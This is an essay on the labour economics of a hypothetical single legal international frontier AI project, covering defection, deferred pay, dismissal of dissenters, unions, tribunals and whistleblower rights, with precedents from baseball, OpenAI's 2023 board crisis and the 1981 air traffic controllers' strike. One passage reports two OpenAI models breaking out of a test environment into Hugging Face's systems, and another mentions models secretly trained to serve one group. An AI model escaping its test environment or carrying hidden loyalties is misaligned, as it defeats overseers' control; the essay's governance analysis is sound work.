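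Harsh penalties can also keep people from coming back. After the Mexican League cut its payrolls, the ban on players who had joined it stopped American teams from taking back those who were eager to return. SABR's *From Mexico to Quebec* notes that the commissioner had exempted anyone who rejoined their team by opening day. A legal project might benefit from a longer amnesty, since people who returned from an unsanctioned project could describe what its staff knew and how many chips it had.

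Scher and colleagues propose interviewing former researchers and monitoring their jobs, which would raise the chance of detection. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could observe. Scher and colleagues cite the Science and Technology Center as a precedent for following the careers of people with dangerous knowledge. There are a few thousand frontier researchers, so this is at least practical. If 20 of the best-known pre-training researchers left their jobs in one year and none would say what they were doing, investigators would have good reason to look for a hidden project.

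Their draft would also protect informants and offer them asylum, and they suggest financial rewards. These measures would deter large projects most, because more people could report them. If each member of a hidden team has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and every report leads to punishment, a team of 20 has a 33 percent chance of exposure that year, and each member would want about $8.2 million a year to join. With 100 people, the chance is 87 percent, and each would want more than $80 million. A careful project could reduce the risk by using aliases and keeping teams apart, as the Shenzhen laboratory and Huawei did, but researchers who cannot discuss their work usually make slower progress.

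Monitoring people's jobs would miss anyone who helped an unsanctioned project without joining it. Parrish and Robinson (2000) observed that weapons expertise had increasingly left the former Soviet Union through foreign specialists trained at local institutes, without anyone emigrating. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. An AI researcher could similarly train an unsanctioned project's staff over video calls while holding a legitimate university job.

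Monitoring would also lead some good candidates to turn down the legal project, because they would face years of interviews after they left, and the project would have to pay the others more. A central list of former researchers, with their current jobs and incomes, would be extremely useful to a foreign recruiter who stole it.

### Paying more to prevent defection

A legal project that took account of the harm done by defectors should pay more than an ordinary monopsonist, since raising pay may cost it little. In the earlier example, a sole employer that posts one rate paid 1,500 researchers 1.25 each and made a surplus of 2,250. Paying 1.30 instead would add 205 to its salary bill but attract another 100 researchers, whose work would be worth 195, so the surplus would fall by only 10.

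A small raise costs the employer little because it has already chosen the pay rate that gives it the largest surplus, and a small change from that rate barely reduces the surplus. An ordinary monopsonist has no reason to accept even a small loss, but for the legal project it would be worth it if the raise prevented enough harm.

Suppose two researchers a year would defect at a salary of 1.25, and each additional 0.25 in everyone's pay would prevent one of those defections. If a defection did $250 million of harm, the best salary would be 1.375, at which the project would lose $62.5 million of its surplus and prevent $125 million of harm. If the harm were $500 million, the best salary would be 1.5, which is what competing employers would pay in the same market. If the harm were greater still, the project should pay more than competing employers would. These figures overstate the benefit of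 higher pay because they ignore that a larger staff would include more people who could defect.

Nobody knows how much harm a defection would do, and it would depend on where the person went. An engineer who joined a project with 16 chips might do almost none, while one who took an efficient training method to a government with a large computing cluster could do a great deal. Effective chip controls would therefore reduce the need for high salaries, except for people who knew how to manage with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues mention one precedent for paying experts to keep them from a rival. After the Second World War, the United States secretly hired German rocket engineers, partly so that the Soviet Union could not.

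A common objection to such payments is that they reward threats to leave. If the project gave raises to people who hinted at offers from abroad, others would do the same, and loyal researchers would earn less than disloyal ones. American baseball was exposed to this problem. Greenberg got a $30,000 raise after Pasquel's offer, and Musial's salary more than doubled. Players Pasquel had ignored would have gained mainly from the minimum salary and the pension.

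The objection is much weaker against a raise for everyone. In the example above, all staff receive the higher salary, so nobody gains by making a threat. Researchers as a group might still exaggerate the danger when negotiating the pay scale, so the project would need its own evidence about who was leaving and where they went. A general raise is also wasteful, because most of the money goes to people who would never defect.

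Individual raises would cost less if the project could identify the few people whose departure would do the most damage. It could base those raises on what each person knew and ignore any offers they claimed to have, so two people who understood the same secret method would get the same raise. Few people would mention such an offer anyway, because the security office might investigate them and withdraw their access.

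The project could also pay part of the supplement later. Suppose it set aside 0.3 a year for each of these people and paid the money out after ten years, unless they had joined an unsanctioned project. A researcher who joined one after five years would lose 1.5, even in a country where no court could punish them. To make up for that loss over three years of work, an open project would have to add 0.5 a year to its offer. Baseball's 1946 pension plan seems to have had a similar effect. Guerrieri cites a New York Times reporter who thought any later rival league would have to contend with the plan when trying to lure players away.

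Deferred pay would be harmful if researchers lost it for taking any other job, because it would keep unhappy researchers from leaving for universities or permitted AI work. They should lose it only for joining an unsanctioned project, and an independent tribunal should decide whether they have done so. Otherwise the legal employer could threaten to withhold the money from its critics.

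## Dismissal and dissent with no other employer

A critic who lost some deferred pay would still have a job at the sole legal project. If the project dismissed the critic, no one else in the member states could lawfully hire that person for frontier AI development. Today, researchers who fall out with their employer can join a rival or start one, as seven former OpenAI leaders did when they formed Anthropic, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). A treaty would make founding such a company a crime.

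### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which means leaving an organisation that is getting worse, from voice, which means staying and trying to change it. One puzzle behind the book was why the Nigerian railway stayed inefficient even though lorries competed with it. Hirschman's explanation was that the customers who cared most about good service, and so were most likely to complain, had switched to lorries. The railway could survive on public money without them.

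By this reasoning, researchers at a sole legal project might raise more objections than OpenAI's do now, because unhappy ones would have nowhere else to do the same work. But Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when they come from people who could leave. An employer can also dismiss its critics, which the railway could not do to its customers.

Suppose a researcher who earns $1.25 million a year is thinking of objecting to a training run. Dismissal would cost the researcher $0.5 million over ten years if a rival laboratory would pay $1.2 million a year, but $9.5 million if the best alternative were a university post paying $0.3 million. If objecting carries a 10 percent chance of dismissal, its expected cost is $50,000 with the rival and $950,000 without it, so without the rival the researcher would have to care 19 times as much about the training run to think the risk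 worth taking.

The rival also lets a researcher avoid the argument by leaving quietly for slightly less money. Without the rival, a researcher who leaves loses as much as one who is dismissed. If critics were completely safe from dismissal, closing the rival would make objecting no riskier, and some people who would have left would stay and argue instead.

People who cannot leave for another employer will probably speak up more if their jobs are secure and managers have some reason to listen, such as a rule that training runs need staff approval. They are more likely to stay silent if managers can easily dismiss them and one objection would probably change nothing. The number of critics also matters, because a project could replace one more easily than 500.

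### The threat to leave OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that the board acted because of a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to its oversight, rather than any single cause. On Sunday, Microsoft promised to hire Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that, by the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. They would stay only if the directors resigned and brought Altman back.

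Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to quit believable. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, the staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone. The head of Salesforce was also recruiting OpenAI researchers, offering to match their salaries, and customers were asking Anthropic and Cohere about switching.

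At first the directors were willing to risk people quitting. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the staff letter accused the board of saying that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A threat to leave has little force against someone who would accept the organisation's collapse. But the board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy the company.

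Nobody knows how many of the 747 signatories would have gone to Microsoft. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and many employees had a financial stake in OpenAI's survival. Still, the case is good evidence that a credible rival offer can lead a board to reverse its decision within days.

The reinstatement at OpenAI is not evidence that this kind of leverage makes AI safer. The staff used it to restore a chief executive whom the directors had accused of resisting oversight, and two independent directors then left the board. Piedmont Exedra reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified to being worried that their replacements had less safety experience. In 2024 OpenAI closed Campbell's team, which studied the risks of AGI, and the Superalignment Team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, though the reinstatement may not have caused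 either closure. Campbell was testifying for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and the jury sided with the company (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)).

If OpenAI had been the sole legal project, its employees could have threatened to leave only for other kinds of work, and most who left would have taken a large pay cut. The board could have waited to see who left. A legal monopoly would strengthen whoever controls the project against its staff. That would help safety if those in control were more cautious than the researchers and harm it if they were less cautious.

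### The dismissal of the air traffic controllers

US air traffic controllers had close to a single employer, because the Federal Aviation Administration ran nearly all civilian air traffic control. In August 1981 more than 11,000 of them went on strike, which federal law forbade. President Reagan gave them two days to return to work, then dismissed those who stayed out and barred them from coming back. President Clinton lifted the bar in 1993.

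Congress's auditors at GAO surveyed the dismissed controllers five years after the strike (*FAA Staffing*, 1986). Over 95 percent had jobs, but only 4 percent were working as controllers, most often for the armed forces. About 70 percent were earning less than they would have at the FAA, half of them much less. Employers had turned down 64 percent for at least one job as a direct result of the strike. For 57 percent, a spouse had had to start work, and 13 percent had lost their homes. About 94 percent were interested in returning.

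The auditors could find addresses for only about 475 of the 800 people they wanted to survey, so they may have missed those whose lives had changed most. The controllers' experience is probably a better guide to AI researchers' loss of occupation than to their loss of income, because a former controller's main skill was of little use elsewhere, while many AI researchers could do well-paid permitted AI work.

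The strike also left the FAA with a severe, lasting shortage of fully qualified controllers. Their number fell from 13,200 to about 3,400 and had recovered only to about 8,300 by September 1985, McLure (1986) told Congress in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities*. Only 58 percent of new recruits passed the FAA's academy, and some of those failed later in training. The New York area control centre had lost 243 fully qualified controllers and had replaced just 57 of them after four years. Its staff worked more than 60,000 hours of overtime in a single year.

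Six years after the strike, the FAA still had fewer qualified staff than before it (GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1987)). In 1991, the workforce was still about 700 people, or 4 percent, short of the FAA's goal, and GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) found staffing problems at some of the country's busiest facilities. These figures slightly exaggerate the damage, because the FAA had believed before the strike that it employed more controllers than it needed.

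Experienced controllers were available throughout. About 500 of those dismissed won their jobs back on appeal. They said they requalified in about four months, while their managers said six. A new recruit needed about three years. The government could have rebuilt the workforce much faster by taking back more of the strikers, but it refused and accepted the delay. Staff who are hard to replace have bargaining power only if their employer cares more about getting the work done than about winning the dispute.

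The FAA was also able to wait. It cut air traffic by about 20 percent after the strike and kept some special restrictions until December 1983. Airlines had no other air traffic control system to use, whereas OpenAI's customers could turn to Anthropic. A sole legal project would be more like the FAA, since no lawful rival could overtake it during a strike. The Consortium would stop building anyway whenever it could not prove its next system safe, so a strike by the people who train models might do it very little harm, but a strike by those who guard the models would be more serious.

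### Alignment researchers who object

Alignment researchers who opposed a training run would probably have less power than the air traffic controllers did. Planes need controllers, but a training run can go ahead without alignment researchers, perhaps faster. A manager who wanted quick results might even welcome their departure.

The project's rules could require the alignment team to approve each run before it starts. The team could then stop a run by refusing, and dismissing all its members would leave nobody to approve it. Managers might instead try to replace the most cautious members one at a time. The team would be better protected if an outside body had to agree to each dismissal, at least while an objection was unresolved.

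Seniority also protects some critics. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Pachocki could presumably get a job at any rival laboratory, and OpenAI would find him hard to replace. A junior researcher has much less protection even now. At the Consortium, either of them would risk prison for publishing such an essay if it revealed anything secret.

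A researcher who objected to a model's release might get some help from outside, since independent experts could test the model once it was public. Those experts could not test a model still in training on a closed site, so a researcher who objected at that stage would have to persuade people inside the project or break the law.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that if governments merged AI companies, fewer independent people would be able to expose malpractice, because competing companies have both the expertise and a motive to examine one another's systems. Hadshar and Davidson worry particularly about secret loyalties, where someone inside the project trains a model to serve one person or group without others knowing. A single project could adopt rules on openness, but they point out that its leaders could drop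 those rules more easily than a company could ignore its competitors.

Hadshar and Davidson were writing about a project for Western countries, with Chinese laboratories still working separately. A project that included China would leave even fewer independent experts. They are unsure whether merging the projects would be good overall, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

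Some outside experts would remain under a treaty, because hosting AI models and data, as Hugging Face does, is permitted work. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. But Hugging Face noticed the problem because its own systems were attacked, and it would have had no such clue if a model had misbehaved inside a site with no internet connection.

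### The employees' statement of 2026

Researchers at different employers can also speak up together. The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, reproduced in Clark's *Import AI 467*, appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face intrusion. It warns that AI may start to improve faster than people can understand or control, and notes that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

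A first-day copy of the list has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*). The number passed 1,200 within a day. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was striking.

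The statement is a poor test of whether employees dare to contradict their employers. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first-day signatories, or 24 percent, were anonymous.

Open letters by American government scientists in 2025 came closer to real dissent. Scientific American (2025) reports that 156 of the 287 signatories (54 percent) of a letter at NASA against budget cuts withheld their names. One person told van Deelen (2025) that NASA staff went to the toilets to talk, and looked under the stalls first. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency had put more than 100 people on leave for signing a similar document. The director of the National Institutes of Health promised to foster respectful dissent, and more than 480 employees there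 signed a letter. The pattern fits the idea that whether employees speak up depends on how safe they feel, but people have many reasons to hide their names, and three agencies are too few to prove it.

*Pacing the Frontier* asked a government to help restrain competing companies. Staff of a sole legal project who signed a similar statement would all depend on the same employer. They would also have nobody independent to address, because the governments receiving their complaint would own the project.

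### A union facing a sole employer

If the project's researchers formed one union, the only legal buyer of frontier research would face a single seller, which economists call a bilateral monopoly. Supply and demand would set limits on pay, and where pay fell within them would depend on how well each side bargained.

In the invented market used earlier, a sole employer that posts one rate hires 1,500 researchers at $1.25 million a year each. Suppose a union negotiates a higher rate for everyone, and the employer then decides how many people to hire. Because the rate is fixed, hiring one more researcher no longer means raising everyone else's pay, so the employer keeps hiring until the last researcher is worth only the agreed rate.

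| Agreed pay ($ million a year) | Researchers hired | Employer's surplus ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (no union) | 1,500 | 2,250 |
| 1.50 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.75 | 1,750 | 1,531 |
| 2.00 | 1,500 | 1,125 |

The union can raise both pay and employment until pay reaches 1.5, which would be impossible if competing employers already paid that much. Above 1.5, higher pay reduces employment. At 2.0, the project hires as many researchers as it would without a union but pays each one 60 percent more.

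A union could also bargain over dismissal. It might insist that nobody be fired for objecting through an agreed procedure, and that an independent panel hear disputed cases. A researcher negotiating alone would find it hard to win such terms from the only legal employer.

The union's main source of leverage would be a strike, but the project's member states might forbid one. The US air traffic controllers' union lost its legal right to represent them in 1981 after an illegal strike. The union that controllers formed to succeed it in 1987 promised never to support an illegal strike. In December 2010 the Spanish government ended a walkout by air traffic controllers by putting them under military law. AI agents could also weaken a strike by doing some of the strikers' work.

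A union might not side with alignment researchers. It would represent the majority, and most of the project's staff might want to train larger models. At OpenAI in 2023, 97 percent of the staff sided with Altman against the directors, and a union there would almost certainly have done the same. Alignment researchers might do better with a separate union, or with rights that the majority could not bargain away.

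### Appeals to a tribunal

International organisations generally have immunity from national courts, so an employee dismissed by CERN usually cannot sue in those courts. After using CERN's internal appeals, the employee can take the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva, which also hears complaints from staff at many other international bodies. The tribunal can cancel the dismissal. If it thinks reinstatement is impossible or inadvisable, it awards compensation instead.

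Compensation may be enough for a dismissed accountant, who can find similar work elsewhere. If dismissal would cost a researcher $9.5 million over ten years, an award of two years' salary would cover $2.5 million of that loss and would not let the researcher work in the field again. A tribunal for the sole legal project should therefore treat reinstatement as the normal remedy.

Powerful member states can force an official out even when a tribunal rules against the dismissal. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The following year the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the job.

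A tribunal would also decide only whether the project had followed its own rules. It could find that managers had unfairly dismissed a researcher for opposing a training run, but it could not stop the run, which might finish long before the judgment. The judges would need access to secret evidence. The project could avoid many cases by hiring people on short contracts and letting its critics' contracts expire, since it is harder to prove that a contract should have been renewed than that a dismissal was unfair.

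### Protection for whistleblowers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives whistleblowers unusually strong protection. Article X covers employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who, in good faith, give credible information about a breach of the treaty or about activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Member states would have to prevent retaliation against them, including dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, visa cancellation and threats. Secrecy agreements could not block these reports. Informants could report anonymously, and they and their families would be offered asylum. Scher and colleagues included these protections partly because the international nuclear inspection system has no explicit equivalent.

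The draft was written for a halt to frontier AI development, so it would need changes before it could protect staff at a sole legal project. A researcher who thought a lawful training run was reckless would have no breach to report. Article X would protect the researcher only if the run posed a serious risk of extinction, and experts disagree about which runs do. A broader rule could protect staff who raised any honest and reasonable safety concern with a named inspector, even if the concern later proved mistaken.

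The inspector's independence would matter greatly. Under the draft, reports go to the coalition of states that enforces the treaty. If the same states also ran the project, they would be hearing complaints about themselves. Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous. If only ten people in a compartment knew about a training run, managers could quickly guess who had reported it.

The ban on blacklisting would help researchers who moved to permitted AI work, where they might otherwise be rejected as the dismissed controllers were. It would do little to protect a career in frontier AI development, because a sole employer can keep someone out without circulating a list. The employer could say that a critic had failed a security check and refuse to give the reasons.

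### A guaranteed right to return

The member states could instead give researchers who resign over a safety decision, or whom the project dismisses during a dispute over one, the right to return to a post at the same grade within two years. In the earlier example, this would reduce the cost of dismissal from $9.5 million to $1.9 million. It would also restore a limited form of exit, because researchers could leave in protest without giving up their occupation.

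The reinstated controllers show that returning is practical. They needed months of retraining instead of years, and fewer than one in ten of their colleagues thought they had made air traffic less safe. About half the current workforce said morale had suffered when they came back, but most thought the effect had since faded. Even so, about 60 percent of the workforce, and 85 percent of managers at the largest facilities, opposed rehiring any of the other strikers. A researcher who returned to the Consortium might likewise face colleagues who resented the protest and a manager who gave them no useful work.

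Frontier AI also changes faster than air traffic control, so a right to return after five years might be worth little. The project would have to repeat its security checks on anyone returning, and it could again use them as an excuse to keep critics out. An independent panel would need to review any refusal. The right should not cover people who have joined an unsanctioned project or leaked dangerous methods.

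An easy return would make resignations less informative. If ten alignment researchers gave up their careers over a training run, the project's governors would have good reason to think them sincere. Ten people who could reclaim their posts in two years would be risking much less, and the governors might take them less seriously. But more people would be willing to resign, including those with children or debts who could not afford to give up a career.
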